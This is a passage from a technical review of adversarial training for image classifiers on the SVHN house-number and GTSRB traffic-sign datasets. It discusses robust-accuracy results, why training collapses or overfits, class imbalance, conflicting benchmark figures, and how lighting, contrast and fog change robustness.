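| MAIL | Sow and colleagues | 93.1% | 65.6% | 41.4% |
| GAIRAT | Sow and colleagues | 91.6% | 64.7% | 39.4% |
| DONE-ADAM | Sow and colleagues | 92.6% | 65.7% | 49.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Fakorede and colleagues | 92.9% | 54.7% | 45.9% |
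| TRADES | Fakorede and colleagues | 92.1% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| VIR-TRADES | Fakorede and colleagues | 89.2% | 58.6% | 50.1% |

MAIL scores almost 8 points higher than ordinary adversarial training against PGD but 5 points lower against AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues found the same reversal for MAIL and GAIRAT on SVHN, and suggest that GAIRAT may make gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network much harder to fool.

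VIR-TRADES, the paper's own method, also reweights images, favouring those that the network labels with low confidence and those whose predictions change most under attack. Its 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack is the highest in the table, though it lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. It reaches 51.0% on CIFAR-10, so the two datasets remain about equally hard to defend.

SVHN has no leaderboard, so it is hard to name a record for 2025 or 2026. The 63.2% that Crawford and colleagues published in 2026 was measured against PGD aimed at one wrong class per image, which is much easier to resist than AutoAttack, so it should not be ranked above the 50.1%. Larger networks and generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 48% to 74%, so SVHN networks can probably reach well above 50%.

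### Training that collapses to one answer

On SVHN, adversarial training at 8/255 can fail from the start. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) got "weak and inconsistent results" at that epsilon and halved it to 4/255. In *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021), three methods got stuck at about 23% accuracy when the attack was at full size from the beginning. These networks had learned almost nothing, since a program that always answers "1", the most common digit, would score about 20%.

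A classifier that gives every image the same answer has one advantage during adversarial training, because no attack can change its output. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a linear classifier with a large enough epsilon, the adversarial loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, which gives every image the same scores.

The case of two equally common classes shows why. Let $y$ be +1 or −1, and measure each pixel value $x_i$ from the midpoint between the two class averages. With weights $w$, the average loss under the worst L-infinity attack is

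$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\!\Big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}\Big).$$

1. Suppose a certain pixel is on average 5 levels brighter than the midpoint in one class and 5 levels darker in the other. Without an attacker, giving this pixel a small weight moves the score in the right direction by 5 times the weight, and the loss falls.
2. An attacker with an epsilon of 8 levels moves the score in the wrong direction by 8 times the weight.
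3. The net effect is 3 times the weight in the wrong direction, so the loss rises. The best weight for this pixel is zero.
4. If the average difference is smaller than epsilon for every pixel, the same argument applies to every weight. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, so no larger set of weights can do better.

House numbers may be especially prone to this because some are light on dark and others dark on light, and averaging the two kinds leaves little difference between digits.

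The theorem does not cover deep networks, which can learn to respond to shapes, not just single pixels. But deep networks start with small random weights and nearly constant outputs, and a full-strength attack can cancel the first weak signals they pick up. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that a larger epsilon made it harder for networks to move away from this starting point, and some ended up giving every image the same answer. They did not test SVHN, so the explanation is plausible there but unproven.

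A larger epsilon also makes the training signal jumpier. A tiny change in the weights can switch the worst attack on a pixel from brightening to darkening, and the gradient used for training then changes abruptly. For two nearby sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\rVert \le L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

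Here $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial loss, and the constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the weights and with the image. In ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is zero and only the first term remains, so nearly equal weights have nearly equal gradients. In adversarial training, the second term remains even when the weights are nearly equal, and it grows with $\varepsilon$.

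### Is the attack simply too strong for house numbers?

*Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) proposes a different cause. In its experiments, training on SVHN under an L2 limit collapsed whenever epsilon was at least 0.5, which is the usual limit for small images. Many SVHN images have a counterfactual, an altered version that truly belongs to another class, about 1 unit away. With an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can move each halfway to the other, so that both become the same picture and no classifier can label it correctly in both cases.

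The numbers fit well, but the paper presents the link as a hypothesis. The link also can't be the main reason for failures at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, because Sow and colleagues and Fakorede and colleagues both trained at that limit and reached about 93% clean accuracy. A good solution therefore exists, and some training runs fail to find it. Yang and colleagues also found that SVHN images with different labels are more than twice epsilon apart, though by a smaller margin than on CIFAR-10.

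Training settings seem to matter a lot. Fakorede and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, while the stuck networks in *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* were trained with a rate that could be as high as 0.15. When the loss changes sharply, large steps could easily push a network back to predicting the same class for every image. But the two studies also differ in other ways, and neither changed the learning rate alone.

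### How a gradual rise in epsilon helps

The usual remedy is to begin with weak attacks. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* raised the size of the attack step on SVHN from 0 to 8/255 or 10/255 over the first five epochs. For one competing method, it used five epochs of ordinary training before introducing attacks.

In the example above, the pixel's difference of 5 levels is still useful while epsilon is 2 levels, so the pixel's weight grows and the network begins to tell the digits apart. A deep network can then combine many such pixels into strokes and curves. By the time epsilon reaches 8 levels, the network no longer depends on differences that the attacker can cancel pixel by pixel.

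For the linear classifier, gradually raising epsilon would only delay the failure, since zero weights are still the best choice at the final epsilon. The gradual increase works only if the network can represent something better than a constant answer at full attack strength, and the successful SVHN runs show that an 18-layer network can.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues raised and lowered epsilon in cycles after an initial warm-up. This gave higher robust accuracy than a constant epsilon, was less sensitive to the learning rate and took no extra computation.

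*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) used this idea before either paper. It trained an SVHN network with a method that proves robustness, and raised epsilon in equal steps from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 2.6 levels out of 255) over the first 50 epochs. As epsilon rose, the network's error at the current epsilon also rose, while its error at the final epsilon fell steadily. The paper took this as a sign that the network was too small to do any better on SVHN.

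### Why single-step training fails suddenly

A second kind of failure appears midway through training with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, after the network has already learned a good deal. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked this failure in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

1. The one-step attack is guaranteed to find the worst allowed change only if the gradient stays the same throughout the allowed set. Early in training this was nearly true. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under the one-step attack.
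2. Training asks only for a low loss at the exact points that the one-step attack produces. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless point.
3. Around epoch 23 the network changed to the second solution. Accuracy against the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

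They measured the bending with a quantity called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within epsilon. It equals 1 if the loss is linear around the image and is near 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. It dropped sharply at the moment of failure.

According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), catastrophic overfitting develops over about one epoch, and new decision boundaries may form around the attacked points so that the network classifies just those points correctly. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the odd result that the network resists full-size perturbations but not smaller ones.

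Many researchers start the one-step attack from a random point, which delays the failure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, not because of the randomness itself. The loss is closer to linear over a short distance. With early stopping, cutting the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start raised PGD accuracy from 36.4% to 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. At an epsilon of 10/255, training with a random start still failed and ended at 0%.

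GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment, which prevented the sudden failure on CIFAR-10 even at large epsilons. On SVHN, however, one-step training with an alignment method was among the three methods that got stuck at 23% in *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*. Keeping the loss surface smooth doesn't help a network that has not yet learned to classify digits. The two failures are easy to distinguish because a collapsed network does badly on clean images, while one that has suddenly failed performs very well until it is tested with PGD.

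### Neighbouring digits, wrong labels and extra images

Most house numbers have more than one digit, and a square crop around a narrow digit often includes parts of its neighbours. A picture of the 4 in "147" may show some of the 1 and the 7, and the correct answer is the digit in the middle. An attacker might be able to make a neighbour more prominent, which should take a smaller change than drawing a new digit. This is a reasonable guess about why attacks overturn so many correct answers on SVHN, but nobody appears to have measured it. Painting over the neighbours before the attack would be a simple test.

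Wrong labels in SVHN's test set can explain very little of the robust error. Ordinary networks agree with about 98% of the test labels, so unpredictable labelling mistakes can affect only about 2% of the images, while an attack on a defended network lowers its accuracy by 47 points. Wrong labels in the training set could do more damage, since adversarially trained networks tend to memorise unusual images.

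The 531,131 additional training images are a more promising resource. They make the training set more than eight times as large, increasing it from 73,257 to 604,388 images. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, most of the later images improved only robustness.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* used SVHN's extra images without their labels, for robust self-training with the TRADES loss. On CIFAR-10, the unlabelled images used in this kind of training may not belong to any of the ten classes. Every extra SVHN image is a digit, so the paper could draw each batch from a single pool without reserving a separate share for unlabelled images.

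These results used an epsilon of 4/255 and can't be compared with the figures for 8/255. Other papers leave out the additional images. For example, *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) trained a mid-sized network at 8/255 on only the 73,257 standard digits. Two SVHN results can therefore differ eightfold in training data and twofold in epsilon, so readers have to check both before comparing them.

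### The weakest traffic-sign classes

The largest classes in GTSRB have more than 2,000 images and the smallest only about 200. Sow and colleagues found that robust accuracy under PGD was 27.0% on the weakest 30% of classes (about 13 of the 43), compared with 59.7% over the whole test set. An attacker who can choose which sign to attack will therefore succeed almost three times in four.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy under PGD, all classes | Weakest 30% of classes | Difference |
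|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 57.8% | 47.2% | 10.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 28.4% | 20.9 points |
| GTSRB | 59.7% | 27.0% | 32.6 points |

GTSRB has the highest average and the weakest tail. An average over test images also counts common signs more heavily, so an average that weighted each kind of sign equally might well be lower.

Unequal class sizes can cause this kind of difference. Sow and colleagues also trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN in which the small classes had a fifth as many images as the large ones. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for the weakest classes fell from 28.4% to 6.3%, and clean accuracy over all classes fell from 82.1% to 69.7%. The drops were smaller on SVHN, where robust accuracy for the weakest classes fell from 47.2% to 33.7% and clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 88.5%. Shrinking some classes also makes the whole training set smaller, so part of each drop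 may come from having fewer images overall.

Class size is not the only possible reason some signs are harder to defend, because CIFAR-10 has weak classes even though its classes are all the same size. Resemblance between signs may also matter. GTSRB contains several speed-limit signs that differ only in the number, and some of these are among its most common signs. Sow and colleagues do not say which signs make up the weakest 30%, so it is unknown how much of the weakness comes from rarity and how much from resemblance.

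Their own method, DONE, gives more weight to images on which the attack does well. The weight of image $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the attacked image and $r$ controls how uneven the weights are. Take two images with losses of 1 and 3. At the beginning of training $r$ is 10, and the harder image counts 1.2 times as much as the easier one. From epoch 40 $r$ is 1, and it counts 7.4 times as much. In the last ten epochs $r$ is 0.1, and the easier image has practically no influence.

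On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy for the weakest classes by 12 points, from 28.4% to about 40%. On GTSRB, the best version raised it by only 1.3 points, to 28.4%. Extra weight gives existing images more influence on training but doesn't add new examples of rare signs.

### Thirty pictures of the same sign

The GTSRB training set has fewer distinct examples than its size suggests. The organisers filmed signs from a moving car and kept 30 frames of each one. The 39,209 training images therefore show only about 1,300 physical signs, or 30 per class on average. A class with about 200 images contains roughly seven signs. CIFAR-100, which already seems short of data, has 500 separate photographs per class.

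As the car approaches, the sign grows and the blur and angle change, but the frames in a series share the same dirt and background and nearly the same light. In the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of independent examples determines how much robustness a network can learn, and 30 related frames provide far fewer of these than 30 separate signs would. This may help explain why GTSRB loses 11 points of clean accuracy even though it is so easy for undefended networks to classify. GTSRB still has the highest robust accuracy of the three datasets, probably because two stop signs resemble each other much more than two cats do.

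Repeated frames of the same sign can also inflate test accuracy. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of poisoned training data, reports an undefended accuracy of 99.90%, above the 99.71% of the best network in the organisers' table. It used 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for testing. These add up to 39,209, the size of the official training set, so the test images apparently came from that set. If the split was random, almost every sign in the test also had frames in the training set, so the network only had to recognise signs it had already seen. The official test set avoids this by using different physical signs.

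### Two conflicting results for GTSRB

In their paper on the purification method CausalDiff, Zhang and colleagues report robust accuracy 16 points higher for ordinary adversarial training on GTSRB than Sow and colleagues do. Most new defences improve robust accuracy by less than that.

| | Sow and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 57.8% | 74.0% |
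| Epsilon in the test | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Network | 18 layers | not stated for this baseline |
| Training images | 39,209 | 39,209 |
| Test images | 12,630 | 512, chosen at random |
| Image preparation | 32×32 pixels | 32×32 pixels, histogram-equalised |

Epsilon is the same in both tests, so it can't be the cause of the 16-point gap. The small test sample isn't enough to explain the gap either. With 512 images, chance can move a robust accuracy of 74% by about 4 points in either direction. Repeated frames make the uncertainty somewhat larger in both studies, but it remains far below 16 points.

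A larger network could account for a few points of the difference. When Fakorede and colleagues replaced their 18-layer network with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 2 points and robust accuracy by 4. Similar gains on GTSRB would explain most of the 3-point difference in clean accuracy and perhaps a quarter of the difference in robust accuracy.

Histogram equalisation is the most likely main cause. It spreads the brightness values of each image over the whole range from 0 to 255. If a sign photographed at dusk has values only between 20 and 60, equalisation stretches these 40 levels by a factor of about six. An attacker who changes the stretched image by 8 levels makes a change equal to little more than 1 level in the original photograph. The nominal epsilon is the same, but the attack is much weaker relative to the sign's contrast.

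Other results in the CausalDiff paper support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks, named AT-4, AT-8 and AT-16 for the strength of their training attacks. Their robust accuracies at 8/255 were 74.8%, 74.0% and 73.2%, so the first and last differ by about eight images. AT-4 was trained on attacks half as strong as those in the test, which would normally leave it noticeably weaker than the other two, unless the test was easy for all three.

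GTSRB-CNN, a classifier from an earlier study of physical attacks, had 62.3% robust accuracy, more than the adversarially trained network of Sow and colleagues, even though it apparently had no training against small changes to pixel values. DOA, a network trained to resist stickers and patches, had 31.3%. The undefended networks that Crawford and colleagues attacked at the same epsilon had 4% or less on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

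The attack may also have been too weak. If equalisation was part of the classifier rather than a step carried out beforehand, its rounding would have blocked the gradients that most of AutoAttack relies on. This is less likely, because Zhang and colleagues describe equalisation as a way of preparing the dataset. Either way, the 74.0% is not comparable with the 57.8%, and the lower figure is the safer estimate for ordinary photographs of signs.

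The same caution applies to CausalDiff's result on GTSRB, 97.9% clean and 80.9% robust accuracy on the same 512 equalised images. It beats AT-8 by 6.6 points on clean images and 6.8 under attack, which is large enough to be interesting. But CausalDiff took almost 5 seconds to classify a single CIFAR-10 image on a graphics processor, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel nearly 70 metres. A large ordinary network took about 0.01 seconds.

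GTSRB has no leaderboard to fix the rules, so studies use different sets of its images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained on 26,640 images, a third fewer than the other two studies, and tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 official test images. To settle the conflict over adversarial training, somebody would need to train one network on equalised images and one on unequalised images, then attack both on the full official test set, with epsilon measured on the original photographs.

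## What do varied lighting and backgrounds change?

In poor light a small perturbation can do more damage, because the object stands out less from its surroundings. A change in lighting can also cause mistakes without any perturbation, and on SVHN an adversarially trained network makes many more of these mistakes than an ordinary one. Changing the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images without changing what they show can move robust accuracy from 33% to 79%. But nobody appears to have measured how robust accuracy on SVHN or GTSRB depends on image brightness or contrast, and there is even less evidence on backgrounds.

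### How low contrast helps an attacker

Suppose a digit is 20 levels brighter than its background. With an epsilon of 8 levels, the attacker can darken the digit by 8 and brighten the background by 8. Only 4 levels of difference remain, so the attack has removed 80% of the contrast. If the digit were 150 levels brighter, the same attack would leave 134 levels and remove only 11%. In general, the share of the contrast that an attacker can remove is

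$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{C},$$

where $C$ is the original difference in levels. When $C$ is 16 or less, the attacker can make the digit disappear or turn a light digit into a dark one.

This mechanism doesn't predict any network's accuracy. A network could still recognise a digit that differs from its background by only 4 levels if it amplified faint shapes, and an attacker usually has better options than fading the whole digit evenly. SVHN may well contain some very faint digits, though. Yang and colleagues found SVHN images with different labels only 24 levels apart, compared with 54 on CIFAR-10, and faint digits on similar walls would produce such close pairs.

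Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect of contrast on undefended networks. They trained a separate network for each dataset at half, normal and double contrast, then attacked each one. On handwritten digits, the three networks had almost the same clean accuracy, between 98.0% and 98.4%. At an epsilon of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 7 to 8 points lower at half contrast than at the other two settings. At 16/255, the difference under the one-step attack grew to 33 points.

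Lowering contrast reduces robustness largely because halving the contrast at a fixed epsilon is much like doubling epsilon. Higher contrast helped in most of the CIFAR tests, but at an epsilon of 16/255, images with doubled contrast sometimes did worse than the originals. Doubling the contrast pushes many pixel values past the ends of the scale, where they lose detail, and it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.6% to 72.2%. On ImageNet, the attacks left every undefended network below 5% accuracy, too low to compare.

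### The same pictures with different pixel values

Defended networks are a better test because their robust accuracy is high enough for differences to be meaningful. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) first showed in theory that two problems can be equally easy without an attacker but very different in difficulty with one.

Take images whose values are all random numbers between 0 and 1. In one problem, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds one half. In the other, it depends on whether the average of all $d$ values does. A perfect classifier exists for both, and a one-to-one rearrangement of the images turns one problem into the other. But the robust errors of the two perfect classifiers are

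$$2\varepsilon \qquad \text{and at least} \qquad 1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 3,072 values and an epsilon of 8/255, an attacker can move one particular value across the middle in 6% of cases, but can push the average across it in at least 92% by moving every value slightly.

Ding and colleagues then altered real images. For CIFAR-10 they used a formula that pushes each value towards black or white, or pulls it towards grey:

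$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12.$$

At $p = 2$ the image stays the same, so two pixels at levels 102 and 153, on either side of mid-grey, remain 51 levels apart. At $p = 4$ they are 114 levels apart, and at $p = 1$ only 10. Two bright pixels move closer together as $p$ rises, so the formula does more than increase contrast.

For each value of $p$, they trained one WideResNet-28-4 normally and another with adversarial training at 8/255, and tested both on images altered in the same way. The attack was ten steps of PGD.

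| Setting $p$ | Distance between the two pixels | Undefended clean accuracy | Defended clean accuracy | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, greyer | 10 levels | 93.8% | 77.5% | 16.3 | 33.0% |
| 2, original | 51 levels | 95.0% | 85.4% | 9.6 | 43.2% |
| 4 | 114 levels | 93.8% | 80.4% | 13.4 | 64.0% |
| 8 | 171 levels | 93.3% | 80.4% | 12.9 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 209 levels | 92.9% | 79.9% | 13.0 | 79.4% |
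| Infinite, only 0 or 255 | 255 levels | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 | 79.7% |

Undefended accuracy falls by 2 points between the original images and $p = 16$, while robust accuracy rises by 36 points. Ten steps of PGD is a weak test, so the highest figures could be somewhat too high, but they probably reflect a real gain. On handwritten digits rounded to pure black and white, a training method with provable guarantees limited the error under attack to at most 3.0%, compared with 37.7% on the original digits.

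Defended networks lose much more clean accuracy on greyer images, as the contrast example would suggest, but stronger contrast does not reduce the loss. The loss disappears only when the images are so coarse that the undefended network has also lost 15 points. Low contrast could therefore explain part of the clean accuracy that defended networks lose on dim pictures, but raising the contrast of normal pictures would not recover that accuracy.

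In a second experiment, which is closer to real lighting, Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction to CIFAR-10. This replaces each value $x$ with $x^\gamma$, which changes the apparent exposure of a photograph. Two dark pixels at levels 20 and 40 end up 29 levels apart with a gamma of 0.6, which brightens the picture, and 12 levels apart with a gamma of 1.4, which darkens it. In bright areas, a gamma of 0.6 reduces differences and 1.4 increases them. The experiment used values from 0.6 to 1.4, again with a new network for each. Undefended accuracy hardly changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of the defended networks varied widely. Two traffic-sign collections with the same signs but different camera settings could therefore give different robust accuracies for the same training method.

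The cause is less obvious than it looks. Ding and colleagues tested two explanations and rejected both:

- Values near 0 or 255 leave the attacker less room, because a pixel can't become darker than black. But letting the attack go beyond the ends of the scale changed robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the CIFAR-10 versions.
- Images of different classes move further apart as $p$ rises, and robust accuracy rises with this distance. But three versions of the handwritten digits with the same average distance between classes differed in robustness. Under attack, networks kept their answers on 89.6% of blurred digits, 94.9% of slightly faded ones and 98.5% of faded black-and-white ones.

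The black-and-white digits had only 79% of their full contrast, yet they were the hardest to attack. This may be because the attacker could move each value by only 0.3, which is too little to push either of two values 0.79 apart past their midpoint. A network that rounds each value to the nearer of the two would recover the digit exactly. Blurred digits have many grey pixels along their edges, and the attacker can push these either way. The number of pixels near the midpoint may therefore matter more than the average contrast.

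### A grey background in place of a black one

Those networks were trained and tested on the same kind of image. Cameras in use also record conditions that were rare or absent in training. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested slightly faded digits on the robust handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained only on black backgrounds. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout, but the attack's success rate changed.

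In the table, 0 is black and 1 is white. The test reduced epsilon in proportion to the contrast, so the attack was no stronger relative to the digit. The fourth column is the background plus epsilon, which is the brightest background the attacker could produce.

| Contrast kept | Background | Epsilon | Brightest attacked background | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
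| 90% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Contrast explains little of the difference in attack success. Two rows keep 90% of the contrast, but the attack succeeds on 15% of digits in one and 83% in the other because its background is slightly lighter. The success rate rises steadily with the brightest background the attacker can reach, and the paper's results at the full epsilon follow the same order. This is probably because training attacks could never make the background brighter than 0.30, so the network learned to ignore anything darker than that and fails once an attack goes further.

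The weakness seems to come from the mismatch between training and testing rather than from the grey backgrounds themselves. When Ding and colleagues faded the original digits by 3% to 7% and trained new networks on them, the networks kept 94.6% to 95.5% of their answers under attack, about the same as on the originals.

SVHN and GTSRB contain many kinds of light and background, which should prevent such a simple failure, but the variety is uneven. A rare GTSRB class includes images of only about seven physical signs, perhaps none of them taken at dusk. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably detect the faded digits by their distance from the training images, so a system could correctly classify a sign in unfamiliar light without warning that it was no longer protected against adversarial attacks.

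### Light as an attack in itself

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let an attacker change an image's brightness and contrast. The brightness attack shifts every pixel value by the same amount, up to 51 levels in either direction. The contrast attack multiplies every pixel value by the same number, between 0.7 and 1.3. Both look like ordinary changes in exposure. The attacker uses a version of PGD to search for the most damaging setting.

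Adding the same number to every pixel preserves contrast until values reach the end of the scale. For example, a digit at level 230 on a wall at level 200 differs from it by 30 levels. Brightening both by 51 raises the wall to 251 but the digit only to the maximum of 255, which reduces the difference to 4 levels.

The networks in the table are WideResNet-34s. GAT, the paper's method, starts from an adversarially trained network and continues training it on pixel attacks combined with changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and rotation. The attack in the last column combines changes in brightness and contrast with a pixel attack at 8/255.

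| Dataset and training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | AutoAttack | Light and pixels combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.4% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 90.3% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| SVHN, GAT | 93.4% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 36.9% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.0% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 52.5% | 10.1% |
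| CIFAR-10, GAT | 83.4% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 40.0% | 30.7% |

On SVHN, the brightness attack lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 3 points and the TRADES network's by 13. TRADES training protects against small changes to pixels, but here it came with less resistance to a change that people hardly notice. House numbers are no more sensitive than other images, since the same attack lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by 15 points on CIFAR-10.

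GAT restores accuracy under the brightness attack to 92.1% and raises clean accuracy on SVHN by 3 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.9%, compared with 44.2% for TRADES. Testing only with PGD would have missed most of this loss, because GAT scores 51.2% under PGD and TRADES 53.3%. A second version of GAT, which also learns the most harmful order in which to apply the changes, beats TRADES under PGD with 54.1% but reaches only 38.2% under AutoAttack. Which network is better depends on whether the attacker can change the lighting, since GAT is 13 points ahead of TRADES against the combined attack.

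The combined attack also offers some evidence on whether poor light makes pixel changes more damaging. Applied separately, brightness changes, contrast changes and AutoAttack lower the SVHN TRADES network's accuracy by 13.1, 7.0 and 46.1 percentage points. Even if each caused errors on entirely different images, the network would still classify 24.1% of images correctly under all three. It classifies only 21.2% correctly under the combined attack, so at least 2.9% of the images are classified correctly under each change alone but misclassified when the changes are combined. The same calculation gives 13% on CIFAR-10. The changes clearly reinforce one another, but the brightness and contrast changes might do so without the pixel attack.

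Tests on ImageNet combined a pixel attack with a single lighting change, in both orders. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the pixel attack alone succeeded on 46.3% of the images that the network had classified correctly. Changing the contrast after the pixel attack raised this to 48.8%, and changing it before the attack raised it to 58.2%. For brightness, the figures were 50.9% and 56.5%. When the lighting changes first, the attacker can fit the pixel changes to the altered image, whereas a later lighting change may spoil pixel changes designed for the original. These results give little sign that lighting changes make the pixel attack itself more effective, because the better order adds only about as many successes as the lighting change achieves alone (10.8% for contrast and 14.6% for brightness).

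### Fog and faded pictures

Fog brightens a picture and reduces its contrast. When Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff on traffic signs, they also measured accuracy in artificial fog, with no attacker. Adversarially trained (AT) networks with higher numbers were trained against stronger attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in fog | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 94.0% | 65.4% | 28.5 |
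| AT-4 | 92.6% | 78.1% | 14.5 |
| AT-8 | 91.2% | 73.4% | 17.8 |
| AT-16 | 89.7% | 69.9% | 19.7 |
| CausalDiff | 97.9% | 86.1% | 11.7 |

Networks trained against stronger attacks lose more accuracy in fog. A network that has learned to ignore differences of 16 pixel levels may also ignore a road sign whose contrast fog has reduced to about 16 levels. With 512 test images, the difference between each network and the next could be chance, but the 8-point difference between AT-4 and AT-16 in fog probably isn't. GTSRB-CNN apparently had no training against pixel attacks and lost the most, which suggests that some adversarial training helps. But it is an older network of a different design, so a network with AT-4's design and no adversarial training would be a better comparison. The CausalDiff tests also used images with equalised histograms, which would undo part of the fog if the equalisation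 came after the fog was added.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers far more networks, comparing the accuracy of 6,466 small designs on CIFAR-10 under pixel attacks with their accuracy on pictures altered in natural ways. At the strongest setting, the rank correlation was about 0.99 for brightness and 0.92 for fog, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the designs identically. High correlations are unsurprising, since some designs are better than others at everything. Contrast was the exception, at about −0.56. The designs that best resisted pixel attacks tended to do worst on strongly faded pictures, which fits the idea that robust networks disregard faint differences.

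The two results on fog are compatible. AT-4, AT-8 and AT-16 use the same method with training attacks of different strengths, while the 6,466 designs differ in architecture. A better architecture can improve accuracy both in fog and under attack, even if stronger training attacks make models more vulnerable to fog.

### Training on models of natural variation

GAT relies on simple formulas for brightness and contrast. Real dusk also changes colours, shadows and camera noise, and no short formula covers them all. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) replaces the formula with a model of natural variation, which can be known in advance or learned from pictures. For traffic signs in different light, the method would work like this:

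1. Collect pictures of signs in bright light and in poor light. They need not show the same signs.
2. Train a generator $G(x,\delta)$ that redraws a picture $x$ in different light. The short list of numbers $\delta$ controls how the result looks.
3. For each training picture, search for settings of $\delta$ that give the classifier a high loss.
4. Train the classifier on the redrawn picture with the original label.

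The aim has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, but the attacker controls the light instead of the separate pixels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(\theta, G(x,\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed settings. The list $\delta$ has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values, but changing it can shift a pixel's value by 100 levels or more.

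*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, reports that the method beat both ordinary training and adversarial training designed for small pixel changes when the lighting, contrast, haze or background colour changed. The tests include contrast changes on SVHN and brightness changes on GTSRB. A generator trained on one dataset can also be used for another, which would help with rare signs that nobody has photographed at night.

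The improvement over ordinary adversarial training is less impressive because that method prepares a network for different changes from the ones tested. The tests also measure accuracy in new conditions, not under AutoAttack, so they don't show what happens to robust accuracy. GAT's results on SVHN suggest that one kind of accuracy may fall as the other rises. The protection also depends on the generator, because one trained without examples of glare from a low sun will not prepare the classifier for it.

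### When training against darkness backfires

Training on the very change that will appear in the test can also make a network worse at resisting it. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a simple case with few training examples. Each example has one useful feature, equal to $s$ in one class and $-s$ in the other, and many features of pure noise. The attacker changes only the useful one, much as darkness hides an object without altering the rest of the scene. With $n$ examples, $d$ features and noise of standard deviation 1, the robust error is roughly

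$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(s-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(s-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and the two epsilons are the attack strengths in training and testing.
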